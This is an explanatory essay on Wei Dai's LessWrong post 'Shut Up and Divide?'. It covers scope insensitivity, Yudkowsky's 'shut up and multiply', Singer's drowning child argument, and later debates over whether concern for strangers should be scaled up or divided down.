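# Wei Dai's "Shut Up and Divide?": should we care more about humanity or less about each stranger?

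## What did Wei Dai notice?

"Shut Up and Divide?" is a short post that Wei Dai published on 9 February 2010 on LessWrong, a group blog about reasoning and its errors. It concerns an inconsistency in how people respond to suffering. Most people feel about as much for one stranger in trouble as for a million. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and wrote many of its early essays, had proposed correcting this by starting from the concern for one person and scaling it up. Wei Dai pointed out that people could also remove the inconsistency by dividing their modest concern for humanity among everybody, which would leave very little for each stranger. He asked what could justify choosing one correction over the other, and he did not claim to know.

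Wei Dai came to these questions from cryptography. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists the early releases of Crypto++, his library of encryption code, and his messages from 1994 on to the Cypherpunks mailing list, whose members wanted to protect privacy with encryption. In 1998 he proposed b-money, an electronic cash scheme that the bitcoin white paper later cited. By 2009 he was writing mostly for LessWrong, where he introduced what became known as updateless decision theory. In this theory of rational choice, an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned anything about its situation.

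### The birds and the oil ponds

Scope insensitivity, also called scope neglect, means valuing a benefit or harm almost the same regardless of how many individuals it affects. LessWrong readers knew it mainly from a survey that Yudkowsky described in his essay *Scope Insensitivity*. Three groups of people said how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 migrating birds, respectively, from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

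The figures come from Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*. They worked at the Research Triangle Institute for Exxon, whose tanker Exxon Valdez had spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in March 1989. Exxon expected the government to claim damages based on contingent valuation, a method of asking people what they would pay for things that aren't sold, such as the survival of wildlife they will never see. The economists tested whether people say they would pay more to save more wildlife.

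In May and June 1991 their recruiters stopped shoppers at two malls in Georgia, and 1,205 of them filled in a questionnaire about wire-net covers that would keep waterfowl out of waste-oil ponds. The three versions differed only in the number of bird deaths the covers would prevent each year. Each shopper saw one version, assigned at random, so the near-equality is between groups, and no individual put the same price on 2,000 birds and on 200,000. The economists excluded protest answers, outliers and replies without a number, which left 855 answers. The median was $25 in all three groups. Individual answers ranged from nothing to $1,000 or more, so a gap of $8 between two averages is meaningless, and the statistical tests found no difference. William Desvousges had expected the survey to pass such a simple test, and wrote in a later preface that the result surprised him.

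Economists dispute whether answers like these show a bias in people or a fault in the questionnaire. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, argued that clear descriptions and careful pretesting can generally avoid the problem. He also argued that economic theory requires only that people not pay less for more, and doesn't specify how much extra they should pay. Critics such as Jerry Hausman were not persuaded. According to the OECD, he was still calling contingent valuation "hopeless" in 2012.

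Wei Dai's puzzle arises for anyone who recognises the pattern in their own feelings, whether or not the bird survey is sound. Yudkowsky cites a survey about chlorinated drinking water that is closer to Wei Dai's subject, because it concerns human lives. The stated risk rose from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, a factor of about 600, while the amount people would pay rose from $3.78 to $15.23, a factor of four.

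Yudkowsky reports two explanations from the psychologists. In the first, people picture a single exhausted bird covered in oil and decide how much to pay based on that picture. Nobody can picture 200,000 birds, so the picture is the same in every version. In the second, people pay for the warm glow of having done their part, which costs the same whatever the number of birds. One of his readers objected that the amount people offer also depends on what they would have to give up, since a person who would spend $100 on ten swans cannot spend $1 million on 100,000. That is a fair reason why the amounts can't rise in proportion to the number of birds, but a weaker reason why they don't rise at all from a starting point of $25 or $80.

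### "Shut up and multiply"

Yudkowsky used the slogan "shut up and multiply" in the essay "Circular Altruism", which the LessWrong series *Rerunning the Sequences* dates to 22 January 2008. In a passage reprinted in Qualia Computing's *In Praise of Systematic Empathy* (2016), he responds to readers who find it cold-blooded to compute expected utility by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. He wanted to "shut up" the feeling of discomfort with a plan, which he said counts for almost nothing against a human life.

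Six days later, in *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*, he explained why he distrusted such feelings when numbers are involved. His main example was an Israeli experiment in which two psychologists asked people to contribute to a costly treatment that would save either a group of eight sick children or one child chosen from the group. The sum needed was the same in both cases, but people gave far more to save the single child, so the larger number lowered contributions rather than just failing to raise them.

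Yudkowsky took this as a malfunction, not as evidence that one child's good fortune is worth less when seven others share it. On his account, a single child holds our attention and stirs more emotion than eight children can when our attention has to spread over all of them. The brain should multiply the emotion by eight, but it "doesn't goddamn multiply". He gave the same diagnosis of people who would pay no more to save 50,000 lives than to save 5,000.

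If a person's feelings can't scale with the number of lives at stake, the person can do the multiplication deliberately and act on the result. He supported this by arguing that lives add up as numbers do, but he did not extend the rule to everything he cared about. He wrote that in music the journey matters to him as well as the destination, but "when lives are at stake, I shut up and multiply."

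Multiplying removes scope insensitivity by taking one's concern for a single person as correct and scaling it up by the number of people. Somebody who does this ends up caring enormously about humanity. The procedure holds the response to the one child fixed, and Yudkowsky assumes in his diagnosis that this response is sound.

### The post of February 2010

In December 2009 an Italian court convicted Amanda Knox, an American student, of killing her British housemate in Perugia. (Italy's highest court cleared her in 2015.) Many LessWrong users thought the verdict was a clear miscarriage of justice and argued over the evidence at length. Wei Dai did not see why the case interested them so much, and he asked about this in a discussion with komponisto, a user who cared a good deal about the case.

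The answers convinced him that he should have been asking why he was so unmoved himself. Someone who comes across a possible injustice will naturally be curious, or even outraged, and that reaction needs no special explanation.

He answered that he had been doing something like Yudkowsky's multiplication in reverse. Both men had noticed scope insensitivity in themselves, thought it crazy, and tried to make their feelings consistent. Yudkowsky kept his concern for individuals and raised his concern for humanity to match. Wei Dai instead observed that his concern for humanity was limited, and concluded that it made no sense to care much about the individuals he happened to come across. He added that he had probably never consciously reasoned this way before writing the post, and he offered the account as a reconstruction of how his feelings had changed.

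This second correction is to divide, which means taking one's limited concern for humanity as correct and spreading it over everyone, so that each stranger counts for little. Wei Dai gave no figures, but we can take some from the bird survey if we treat the first and third groups' averages as one person's answers.

| | 2,000 birds | 200,000 birds | Value of one bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers given | $80 | $88 | 4 cents, or 0.044 cents |
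| After multiplying | $80 | $8,000 | 4 cents |
| After dividing | $0.88 | $88 | 0.044 cents |

The first row is inconsistent because a bird is worth about ninety times as much in the small group as in the large one. The other two rows are consistent, since a hundred times as many birds are worth a hundred times as much, but they differ in the value of a single bird. For people, the corresponding quantity is the weight per person, or how much one stranger's welfare counts against one's own interests. Multiplying gives a much larger weight than dividing does.

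Wei Dai found it odd that both changes of feeling seemed to have worked, at least largely. Yudkowsky had devoted his life to improving humanity's lot, and Wei Dai could easily ignore news and discussions about Amanda Knox. If one of the changes had proved psychologically impossible, there would have been less to decide.

The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from only two people, one of whom is describing himself. A reader objected in the comments that nobody can literally feel a quadrillion times more for the future of humanity than for a sick child on a train, so multiplying must change decisions more than emotions. Another noticed that the Knox case does not separate the two corrections very well. A person who multiplies would also have reason to ignore it, because one prisoner's fate is tiny beside everything else they could spend the time on. The difference is clearer when a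 stranger's interests compete with one's own. If saving a stranger's life costs a month's salary, a person who multiplies has a strong reason to pay, while one who divides may have hardly any. None of this affects the question of which correction would be right, whether or not anyone has fully carried it out.

Wei Dai wrote that they cannot both be right, but that the apparent symmetry between them "seems hard to break". The rest of the post consists of questions.

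Wei Dai first asks which ethical principles could decide between multiplying and dividing. People respond strongly to the sight of one person suffering and weakly to the suffering of large parts of humanity. Both responses are natural to humans, so he then asks why people should derive their values from the first and treat the second as a defect. The brain produces both responses, so someone who blamed the weak one on how the brain handles numbers would still have to explain why the strong one has authority and the weak one has none.

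His third question allows for the possibility that people should make neither correction and keep their scope insensitivity, as they keep their boredom. Boredom also makes the value of a thing depend on how much of it there already is. He had compared the two a few months earlier, in a September 2009 post called "Boredom vs. Scope Insensitivity".

The last two questions are about values in general. How much of what people take to be their values comes merely from not having thought things through or noticed symmetries like this one? And if many values did begin as errors or limitations of thought, have people lived with them so long that the errors are now an essential part of who they are?

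### What Wei Dai did not claim

Wei Dai reports that he had drifted towards caring less. He cannot show that this change is better or worse grounded than the opposite one, and he asks for a principle that would decide between them. The post offers no advice, though its title, which plays on a slogan, and his own change of feeling make it easy to read as advice.

In 2022, in *Questioning the Foundations of EA*, Wei Dai brought the post to the attention of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. He thought it also counted against an argument many of them start from. The philosopher Peter Singer asks whether you would ruin your clothes to save a child drowning in a pond, and argues from the obvious answer that you have a duty to help children far away. That argument, too, starts with a strong response to one person and extends it to others.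 Wei Dai wrote that he remained morally uncertain, that he did not consider his arguments knockdown ones, and that there were probably counterarguments he had not met. But he complained that many effective altruists might trust the foundations of their movement too much because they had never come across the problem.

In the discussion that followed, one participant thought Wei Dai was arguing for dividing. Wei Dai corrected this, replying that the post had spoken of an apparent symmetry and that his conclusion was that "we are confused and should be uncertain".

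So Wei Dai presents dividing as an alternative that the case for multiplying has not yet ruled out. If the two are symmetrical, noticing scope insensitivity does not by itself show that we should care much more about humanity, or that we should stop caring about strangers.

In a later LessWrong comment, Wei Dai recalled that many of his early posts there pointed out places where Yudkowsky's essays had not been careful enough, and he named "Shut Up and Divide?" and "Boredom vs. Scope Insensitivity" as examples. Earlier in the same thread, he wrote that he was still extremely grateful to Yudkowsky for creating the community, and that he had repeatedly accused both Yudkowsky and academic philosophers of being too confident in their philosophical reasoning.

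## Why does consistency not settle the matter?

Yudkowsky made a serious argument that the value of saving lives adds up. Someone who divides, and so cares less about each stranger, can accept all of it, because it concerns the ratio between the value of saving many people and the value of saving one, and leaves open how much saving one person is worth.

### Why lives should add up

In *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*, Yudkowsky considers what would follow if helping the eight sick children really were worth less than helping one. Billions of other children are alive whichever child we help. If their number lowered the value of helping one more, he asks how 1,329,342,410 happy children could be significantly better than 1,329,342,409, while adding another seven would make things somewhat worse.

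He holds instead that the value of saving a life doesn't depend on how many other people exist. Three lives are worth 1 + 1 + 1, and a fourth adds another 1. In May 2007 he imagined finding two deaf children asleep on a railway track, pulling one clear of an oncoming train, and then stopping to sip a Diet Pepsi because he had already done an unimaginably good deed. Nobody would accept that excuse, since the second child has as much to lose as the first had.

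Let V(n) be the value of saving n strangers, with V(0) = 0. If each further rescue adds the same amount w, the weight per person, however many people are already safe, then V(n + 1) − V(n) = w for every n, and so V(n) = wn. On this view, called additive valuation, saving n people is worth n times as much as saving one.

The formula also assumes that everyone counts equally. Without that assumption, the values still add, but w can differ from person to person. A reader of Wei Dai's post preferred this version and suggested renaming the slogan "shut up and sum", because we don't care equally about all humans. But equal weights are the obvious choice for strangers we know nothing about.

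Additive valuation is a stronger requirement than economists usually impose. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2015), in *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality*, tested whether the amounts people would pay for each part of a package of water improvements sum to what they would pay for the whole. Standard utility theory implies that they should, provided that people value each part on top of the parts they already have, but in the survey they did not. Suppose someone would pay $10 to clean up one lake and, once it is clean, $5 to clean up another. That person should be willing to pay $15 for both, and is consistent even though they value two clean lakes at less than twice as much as one. So consistency in the economists' sense doesn't require us to value lives in proportion to their number. For that we also need Yudkowsky's claim that one rescue doesn't reduce the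 value of the next.

He supports the claim with an example. A person who puts $20 into each of five efforts that save 5,000 lives apiece spends $100 and saves 25,000 people. If the same $100 could have saved 50,000 people through a single effort, the person has done half as well as they could. Anyone who would rather save 50,000 people than 25,000 should therefore look at how many lives each dollar saves. This is sound advice for someone with $100 to give, but a preference for saving more lives doesn't determine whether to give $100, $1 or $10,000.

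### Where the weight comes from

In V(n) = wn, w can be any positive number. Someone who wants to derive w from their own feelings has to decide which feeling to trust. Let v(m) be their uncorrected response to m people in trouble. If they take that response as right, each of the m people is worth w = v(m)/m, and saving any other number n is worth n × v(m)/m.

When we multiply, we trust our response to one person and scale it up to humanity, whereas when we divide, we trust our response to humanity and split it among everyone. Suppose eight billion people are alive and our response is the same amount, c, however many people it concerns. If we multiply, each stranger is worth c and humanity is worth eight billion times c. If we divide, humanity is worth c and each stranger is worth one eight-billionth of c.

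The formula works equally well with any value of m between these two. A person might trust their response to a village of 150, perhaps because that is the largest group they can think of as individuals. Each villager is then worth c/150, and humanity about 53 million times c. This person now cares less about each individual than before, and far more about humanity. One of Wei Dai's readers reported changing in both ways, and another saw no contradiction in dividing at the low end while multiplying at the high end.

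The bird survey in *Scope Insensitivity* shows how much depends on the choice of m, if we again treat the three groups' averages as one person's answers.

| Answer trusted | Value of one bird | 2,000 birds | 20,000 birds | 200,000 birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 for 2,000 | 4 cents | $80 | $800 | $8,000 |
| $78 for 20,000 | 0.39 cents | $7.80 | $78 | $780 |
| $88 for 200,000 | 0.044 cents | $0.88 | $8.80 | $88 |

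Each row agrees with the survey in exactly one place, and somebody who trusts that answer has to revise the other two.

The figures illustrate the arithmetic but don't measure anyone's values, because they come from separate groups of people and income limits what people can pay. The economists discarded any offer above a quarter of the respondent's income, and about three in ten of the shoppers earned less than $25,000. If those shoppers had multiplied and offered $8,000 for 200,000 birds, the economists would have discarded their answers.

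Consistency leaves other choices open too. *On expected utility, part 2* defends expected utility maximisation (EUM), the rule of choosing whatever has the highest expected utility. If your answers are inconsistent, the essay says, EUM "tells you to revise them, but it doesn't tell you how." In its example, a gardener wants to go for a walk but has heard that deer may eat the garden. If the garden is worth ten walks, the gardener should stay at home when the chance of deer is above one in ten. If it is worth 150 walks, a chance of one in a hundred is reason enough to stay. Each valuation is consistent, and the gardener has to choose between them.

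The essay treats lives as an easier case than gardens because lives come in natural units and the value of one is plausibly independent of what happens to the others. That makes it easy to compare one rescue with another, but comparing a rescue with an afternoon walk still requires deciding how much weight to give each.

### What differs in practice

Two people who share a fixed charity budget will agree on how to spend it even if one multiplies and the other divides. If saving one stranger is worth w, saving 50,000 is worth 50,000w and saving 25,000 is worth 25,000w, so saving 50,000 is better for any positive w.

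For the same reason, we can't tell how much somebody values a life from the way they run a relief fund. *The value of a life* illustrates this with a story about people who never die of old age but owe a dragon a yearly tax in gold. The dragon eats anyone whose tax goes unpaid. The people organise their whole economy to save as many of one another as possible, and saving one more life costs about as much as a thousand cinema tickets. Alice, one of the citizens, concludes that a life is worth no more than the pleasure of a thousand viewings. She has confused the price of a life with its value, because the price is low only due to the hard trade-offs the dragon forces on them. Without the dragon, they would give up far more to save a friend. A person who divides would arrive at the same price if they were managing the gold.

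The two corrections lead to different choices when people spend their own money. Suppose saving a life costs $5,000, which fits the essay's estimate of a few thousand dollars in poor countries. A scope-insensitive person might be willing to give up $100,000 to save one stranger and the same amount to save all of humanity. If they multiply, they should pay the $5,000 and keep paying for further rescues until they are so poor that the next $5,000 matters more to them than a stranger's life. If they divide, each of eight billion strangers is worth about a thousandth of a cent to them, and they should keep the $5,000 unless it would save 400 million people.

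One of Wei Dai's readers found the larger weight hard to live with. As a child he had read a story about a Christian who, in a world full of starving people, couldn't justify spending even enough to keep himself alive. The story troubled him for years, and he still felt that every haircut or latte he bought was killing someone. Another reader, who had pledged a large fraction of his income to charity, recommended deciding how much to give about once a year and then living on the rest. That makes a large weight easier to live with, but the weight still requires a large pledge.

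The reader who noticed that both corrections advise ignoring the Amanda Knox case estimated that, if an independent investigation found that she should go free, an American's fair share of a fund to free her would be less than a penny. Just stopping to think about the case had already taken time worth more than that. The same reader suggested a better test. Some people would cry more over a torn-off fingernail than over the news that a thousand strangers had died on the far side of the planet. If they really had to choose between the fingernail and the strangers' lives, should they keep the fingernail? On the figures above, a person who divides would keep it, because they value the thousand strangers at little more than a cent.

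This reader also noticed that a principle of division, if it applied to everyone, would apply to Wei Dai as much as to Amanda Knox, because humanity includes the person doing the dividing. If that person spreads their concern for humanity evenly over all eight billion people, their own share is as small as anybody else's. A stranger's welfare would then count exactly as much as their own, which is as much weight as most people who multiply would ever give it.

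So dividing makes strangers matter little only to someone who exempts their concern for themselves from the division. This exemption is consistent, and most people do care about themselves differently from how they care about humanity. People who multiply usually exempt their self-concern too. But the exemption is a further choice about values that doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

### Keeping the insensitivity

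Wei Dai had also asked whether people should make either correction at all. In his September 2009 post on boredom, he asked readers how much they would pay to see a typical film once, and how much to see it a hundred times. He then asked how much they would pay to save one stranger, and how much to save a hundred. A typical person will not offer a hundred times as much for the larger number in either case. Yudkowsky had treated boredom as a gift of evolution that we should safeguard, and scope insensitivity as an obvious error. Wei Dai compared the two to see how they differed.

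Dai thought the insensitivity was more likely an adaptation, like boredom, than an arithmetic error, because the brain has little trouble multiplying by eight in other contexts and the insensitivity begins with numbers as low as two. A reader warned him against assuming that every system in the brain can multiply. He replied that he was claiming only that multiplying wasn't this system's function, not that the system was capable of it.

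Wei Dai also separated feelings from decisions. Yudkowsky's slogan is about decisions, and nobody recommends following it for films. We value watching a film only for the enjoyment we get, so it would be absurd to sit through one a hundred times as if it weren't boring.

Wei Dai acknowledged that the comparison starts to fail here. Some people say they value saving lives independently of how it makes them feel, and some of them value lives in proportion to their number. He therefore used boredom to check their reasons, since an argument for valuing lives in proportion to their number should not work equally well for films. "Lives are valuable because saving them feels good" does not pass this check, because watching a good film also feels good.

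Yudkowsky's argument is stronger. One reader remarked that watching a film a hundred times is comparable to saving the same person a hundred times. The hundredth stranger has not yet been saved, so if the value of rescues diminishes, it does so only for the rescuer.

Some people are happy to accept that. In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter defended a man called Daniel, whose concern for birds grows more slowly with each bird he saves. How much Daniel values another dollar depends on how many dollars he has, not on how many exist in the world. In the same way, his concern for another bird might depend on how many birds he has saved. He always prefers saving more birds to saving fewer, and nothing on the far side of the planet affects his choice, so Yudkowsky's point about distant lives doesn't apply to him.

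Daniel's position is coherent, but it has the strange consequence that the man who has just rescued the first child from the railway track would have a weaker duty to rescue the second than a passer-by who has never rescued anybody.

It also leads to odd choices under risk. *On expected utility, part 2* describes a thousand people drowning, and a rescuer who can either save one of them for certain, chosen at random, or take a 1 per cent chance of saving them all. If each life saved adds the same value, w, the certain rescue is worth w and the gamble 10w, so people who multiply and people who divide both gamble. Suppose instead that a rescuer's concern grows with the square root of the number saved. The certain rescue is then worth 1 and the gamble about 0.3, so this rescuer saves one person. But all thousand would want the rescuer to gamble, because that gives each of them a 1 per cent chance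 of surviving, compared with 0.1 per cent under the certain rescue.

Daniel's concern at least keeps rising, but someone who leaves their insensitivity uncorrected and offers $80 for a group of strangers of any size would pay $80 to save a hundred people together and $8,000 to save the same hundred one at a time. Boredom doesn't create this discrepancy, because later viewings are worth less however we buy the tickets. To be as consistent about strangers, a person would have to keep a lifetime tally of everyone they had helped and care a little less each time, and ordinary sympathy doesn't seem to work like that.

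Wei Dai did not think people should completely remove either their boredom or their scope insensitivity. Someone who removed only some of their boredoms might keep repeating the one activity that never bored them. If they removed all of their scope insensitivity, they might sacrifice everything else they value to help strangers who care little about them. He bet that people who thought carefully about it would choose to become more empathetic, but would stop short of valuing lives in full proportion to their number.

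## Is there a good reason to multiply?

### The child in the pond

Peter Singer's drowning child argument of 1972 is the best-known argument that leads from concern for one person to concern for people everywhere. In the philosopher Travis Timmerman's summary, in *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown* (2015), the first premise is that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad. The second is that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything nearly as important, it is wrong not to. The third is that we can prevent such suffering and death without such a sacrifice by donating to aid agencies. The conclusion is that it is wrong not to donate.

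Singer's argument depends mostly on the claim about sacrifice, which seems like common sense in the case of the child in the pond, since muddy clothes are trivial beside a death. Singer then argues that it makes no moral difference how far away the child is, or how many other people could help and don't. If he is right, we are as obliged to help a child dying abroad as the child in the pond, and we should keep giving until giving more would mean sacrificing something nearly as important as a child's life.

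In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that, to him, the drowning child was the core of effective altruism. That remark prompted Wei Dai's objection in *Questioning the Foundations of EA*. Suppose we agree that a child drowning in a nearby pond and a distant child have equal claims on us. We could make our judgments consistent by doing far more for distant children, or by deciding that the child in the pond matters as little to us as distant children apparently do.

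On the figures used earlier, a person who divides values a stranger at about a thousandth of a cent, and would walk past the drowning child to keep their shoes dry. Timmerman reports that people almost universally think we must rescue the child, so dividing means rejecting that judgment. This counts in Singer's favour, but it doesn't settle the matter by itself, because our certainty about the child may come from the same emotional response whose authority Wei Dai is questioning.

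Singer has another defence, because he distrusts intuitions about particular cases. Timmerman suggests that Singer's confidence rests on the plausibility of the general principle. If so, somebody who divides would have to reject the principle too, or claim that a pair of shoes is as important as a stranger's life.

Wei Dai said that he had not seen anyone else make his argument or refute it, but that he knew little of the academic literature. The critics of Singer whom Timmerman surveys mostly make different arguments. Frances Kamm holds that distance is morally relevant. Libertarians such as Jan Narveson come closest to dividing, since they hold that we have no duty to help people we haven't harmed, not even the child in the pond. But a libertarian can deny the duty and still think the child's life is enormously valuable.

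Other critics doubt that donations do what Singer expects. Crooked Timber's *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* (2024) points out that South Korea went from great poverty to wealth within a generation, and that outsiders' charity was probably not a main cause. The essay accepts the pond as a model of our immediate duties but not of the relation between donors and the distant poor. If this is convincing, it is a reason to look for better ways of helping rather than to care less about the people in need.

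Timmerman grants Singer that aid works and that distance doesn't matter, but he changes the number of ponds. In his version, hackers are taking $200 from Lisa's bank account every five minutes and will continue until she reaches the bank. On her way she finds hundreds of ponds, each with a drowning child she could pull out in about five minutes. An hour of rescuing saves twelve children and costs her $2,400. Once she enters the bank, the remaining children drown. The same thing happens every day for the rest of her life.

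Singer's principle requires Lisa to give up her house, her books and everything else beyond the necessities of a healthy life, and never to rebuild. Timmerman thinks morality allows her to stop in time to enjoy at least one evening at the theatre in the next eighty years, which is enough to refute the principle. He argues that people who judge Singer's case assume it happens only once, so they can consistently agree to lose $200 for one child and refuse to spend their whole lives making the same sacrifice.

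Timmerman's position stops short of dividing, because he still thinks we must rescue the child in Singer's pond and is inclined to say that Lisa must rescue a great many. A person who divides could let them all drown to save the first $200. But like Wei Dai, Timmerman uses a response to large numbers to challenge a principle that a response to one person had seemed to support. Singer's defenders cannot easily dismiss our intuitions about Lisa as unreliable, because that would cast doubt on our intuitions about the single child too. In *Save the children!* (2016), a reply in the same journal, Artūrs Logins calls the common-sense intuitions Timmerman relies on "putative". Timmerman concedes that a committed utilitarian would tell Lisa to keep rescuing.

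The pond example therefore supports much more concern for strangers than most people show, at least for anyone unwilling to let the child drown. It supports multiplying only if they would give the same answer at the thousandth pond as at the first.

### Wanting to want to help

Wei Dai's readers have tried more directly to break the symmetry between multiplying and dividing. In *All of lukeprog's Comments + Replies*, lukeprog, a grantmaker at the foundation Open Philanthropy, says that much of his behaviour shows he doesn't want to help strangers, animals or future people. But he does "want to want to" help strangers, and he sometimes makes sacrifices to act on that desire. He finds in himself no desire not to want to help them.

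He also admits that he often forgets this when he argues for effective altruism. He appeals to the other person's occasional desire to help strangers and suggests that they generalise that, rather than their clearer and more common lack of interest in strangers. He thinks appealing to their second-order desires would be more honest, though it would complicate the conversation.

For a person with lukeprog's attitudes, this does favour one of the two responses. But lukeprog claims it only for himself, and not everybody shares his attitudes. A LessWrong reader who divided as Wei Dai did was more disgusted by people who care about small groups but not large ones than by the suffering of the large groups. Another participant wrote that not caring was the only way they had found to cope.

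There is also reason to be suspicious of where the wish to be more generous comes from. In a different discussion, Wei Dai called morality "in large part a status game", and added that people rarely say so because saying it lowers their status. Kirmani, in *All of Daniel Kirmani's Comments + Replies*, cites experiments on people whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated. He takes them to show that one part of the brain makes decisions and another explains them, and he believes the explaining part evolved to produce reasons that sound good to the tribe. If either of them is right, we should expect people to wish they were more generous whether or not they ever become so. One of Wei Dai's early readers pointed out that somebody whose actions fall short of their values can change either one, and that everyone around them would much prefer that they change their actions.

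An unflattering origin doesn't make a desire wrong. Sympathy for a drowning child also evolved, and few people want to lose it for that reason. But a person who relies on the second-order desire should check whether they still have it after considering how they might have acquired it.

People who want to want to help strangers know the direction in which they want to change, but not how far. Their desire is compatible with doubling the very small weight they give each stranger, or with multiplying it by a million. So this argument supports more concern than now, but only among people who have the desire.

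### Small groups and hostile neighbours

Ezra Newman, another participant in the 2022 discussion, made an evolutionary argument for multiplying. Our ancestors lived in tribes of at most a few hundred people, and he thought our intuitive concern stops growing in proportion to numbers at roughly that size. He argued that the intuition works as it should within that range, and that now that we can affect millions of people, we should extend it to them instead of letting our poor response to millions overrule it.

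The claim about numbers doesn't fit the Israeli experiment, in which people gave less to help eight children than to help one. If our concern already fails to grow when the group is only as big as a family, the size of a tribe can't explain why. And trusting our response to a whole tribe would be like trusting our response to the village of 150, a response much weaker than multiplying would make it.

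Kirmani objected that the argument proves too much. His sex drive evolved before condoms, so by the same reasoning he should have as many children as possible. His taste for sweet food evolved before industrial farming, so he should drink as much corn syrup as he can. His bias against people who look different evolved before a global economy made it profitable to trade with them, and extending that bias would make him a neo-Nazi.

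Newman replied that he meant only that when our intuition about a small number conflicts with our intuition about a large one, we should lean towards the small-scale intuition. Condoms and corn syrup don't involve that kind of conflict, so the reply deals with those two examples. But Wei Dai had asked for an independent reason to favour the small-scale intuition, and the reply doesn't give one.

Wei Dai objected that even early humans could affect people outside the tribe. They had neighbours, whom they raided and fought, and they evolved to care much less about them. Kirmani asked why compassion for one's own group should scale up when contempt for other groups should not. Newman conceded that this was a good point.

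It damages the argument because the puzzle concerns strangers. In a tribe of 150 everybody knew everybody, so a stranger was usually from a neighbouring tribe. If we followed our evolved small-scale responses, we would be warm towards people we know and wary of people we don't.

Another LessWrong reader started from the same evolutionary history as Newman but sided with Wei Dai's correction. This reader thought that empathy evolved to let people function in small groups and can't hold together a society too large for its members to keep track of one another. On this view, large societies depend on formal arrangements such as money and hierarchy, in which empathy has marginal value at best. Evolution may well explain why we have both the strong response and the weak one, but Newman needs it to show which one we should trust, and two people have drawn opposite conclusions from the same history.

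### Levelling up

Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher who defends utilitarianism, explains why the weak response might be mistaken. In *Leveling up impartiality*, he argues that we should raise our concern for strangers to the level that those closest to us deserve. He rejects the common idea that impartiality means caring as little about our friends as we now care about strangers.

His argument begins with the observation that when we get to know somebody, we usually come to care about them more and discover reasons to wish them well. These reasons seem to lie in the other person, not in our relationship with them. Perhaps they are funny or brave, and they were so before we met them. So when we were indifferent to them, we failed to see reasons that already existed. Every stranger is in the position our friends were once in, so we can infer that similar reasons apply to them, even though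 we can't feel their force.

Wei Dai's puzzle needs this kind of answer, one that gives a principled reason for treating the two responses differently. We care about a friend because of what we know about them, but we are indifferent to a million strangers only because we know nothing about them. If that is right, someone who divides is letting ignorance determine how much they care about each stranger.

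Wei Dai doubted that we care more about people because we know more about them. A father cares more about his own child, even one he has never seen, than about other people's children. Many married couples know each other better every year but love each other less. Dai also cited the Cinderella effect, the finding that parents tend to treat stepchildren worse than their biological children. In all these cases concern depends on the relationship rather than on knowledge, as we would expect if it evolved to help relatives and win allies.

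Chappell answered that a general tendency can have exceptions, and that he wasn't offering a complete theory of the emotions. He also didn't expect anyone to feel as much for strangers as for friends. He was generalising from what we recognise when we think about the people we know best. He compared this with Thomas Nagel's argument that my pain gives everyone a reason to relieve it, not just me. When asked which features make people worth caring about, he left the answer open, but ruled out features like "they're nice to me". David Velleman and other philosophers think that being a person is enough.

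Wei Dai then proposed a test. An acquaintance is drowning in one pond and a stranger in another that is slightly closer, and you will never see either again. For what fraction of the people you know, including colleagues, would you instinctively run past the stranger to save the acquaintance? Chappell said perhaps 90 to 99 per cent, and was baffled that anyone would expect otherwise. Wei Dai, who had thought the preference for acquaintances very weak, concluded that the two of them differed psychologically.

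Chappell had called it undeniable that we care more about people we know than about strangers, but the exchange suggests that the strength of this tendency varies a good deal. Even his own answer fits both theories, because we both know more about an acquaintance and have a relationship with them. Wei Dai also asked why, if our concern does depend mostly on relationships, we should on reflection want to remove that dependence and value people only for their own features. Chappell did not answer this question in the exchange.

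If Chappell's argument succeeds, it goes further than any of the others. The reasons to care about one stranger don't weaken when there are more strangers, so the strangers' values add up. He also starts from our concern for a close friend, which is greater than most people's concern for an unknown child in a pond, so his argument gives each stranger even more weight than Yudkowsky's procedure does.

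In *Beneficentrism*, Chappell (2022) defends the more modest claim that every sensible moral view should treat helping others as really important, however distant or different they are. He thinks almost all of utilitarianism's important practical consequences follow from this, even without a demand to be fully impartial. Many people who would never multiply could accept the claim, but someone who divides could accept it only if "others" means others in very large numbers. It therefore still needs an argument like levelling up.

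### Love of strangers

A participant called mlsbt defended multiplying as the more humane of the two ways to be consistent, because only multiplying preserves our concern for individual strangers, and mlsbt regarded caring as a higher virtue than consistency. As evidence, mlsbt argued that people don't imagine ideal societies full of people who divide. The inhabitants may love their own families most, but they aren't indifferent to suffering far away.

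Wei Dai replied with a thought experiment about a machine that modifies brains. We offer a hundred random people a choice between three settings:

- **M** makes you care much more about humanity in aggregate than about your friends, your family and yourself.
- **D** makes you care much less than you do now about strangers you happen to come across.
- **S** changes nothing.

He doubted that most people would choose M. He also thought that imagining a utopia answers a different question, because in a utopia everyone has changed. He compared this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. We might press a button that makes both players cooperate and still refuse to cooperate alone. Similarly, we might want to live among people who multiply without wanting to be the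 only one who does.

mlsbt expected most people to choose S, because modifying your brain is frightening, and almost nobody to choose D. Many would accept a milder version of M that simply made them care much more about strangers, especially if they were choosing as the people they would ideally like to be. mlsbt also rejected the comparison with the prisoner's dilemma, since everyday acts of altruism don't have that structure. This seems right about a donation to people who will never be in a position to repay it. The donor does not need anyone else's cooperation for the gift to do good.

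Wei Dai's deeper objection to using utopias as evidence was that his own altruism is about how well people's lives go, not what they value. If a superintelligent AI gave people in a utopia the same quality of life whether or not they loved strangers, he saw no reason to care whether they did. He added that people have imagined very different utopias, depending on their religion or ideology. mlsbt answered that nearly all religion and literature treat love for people outside one's family as a central human value, one that grows stronger on reflection.

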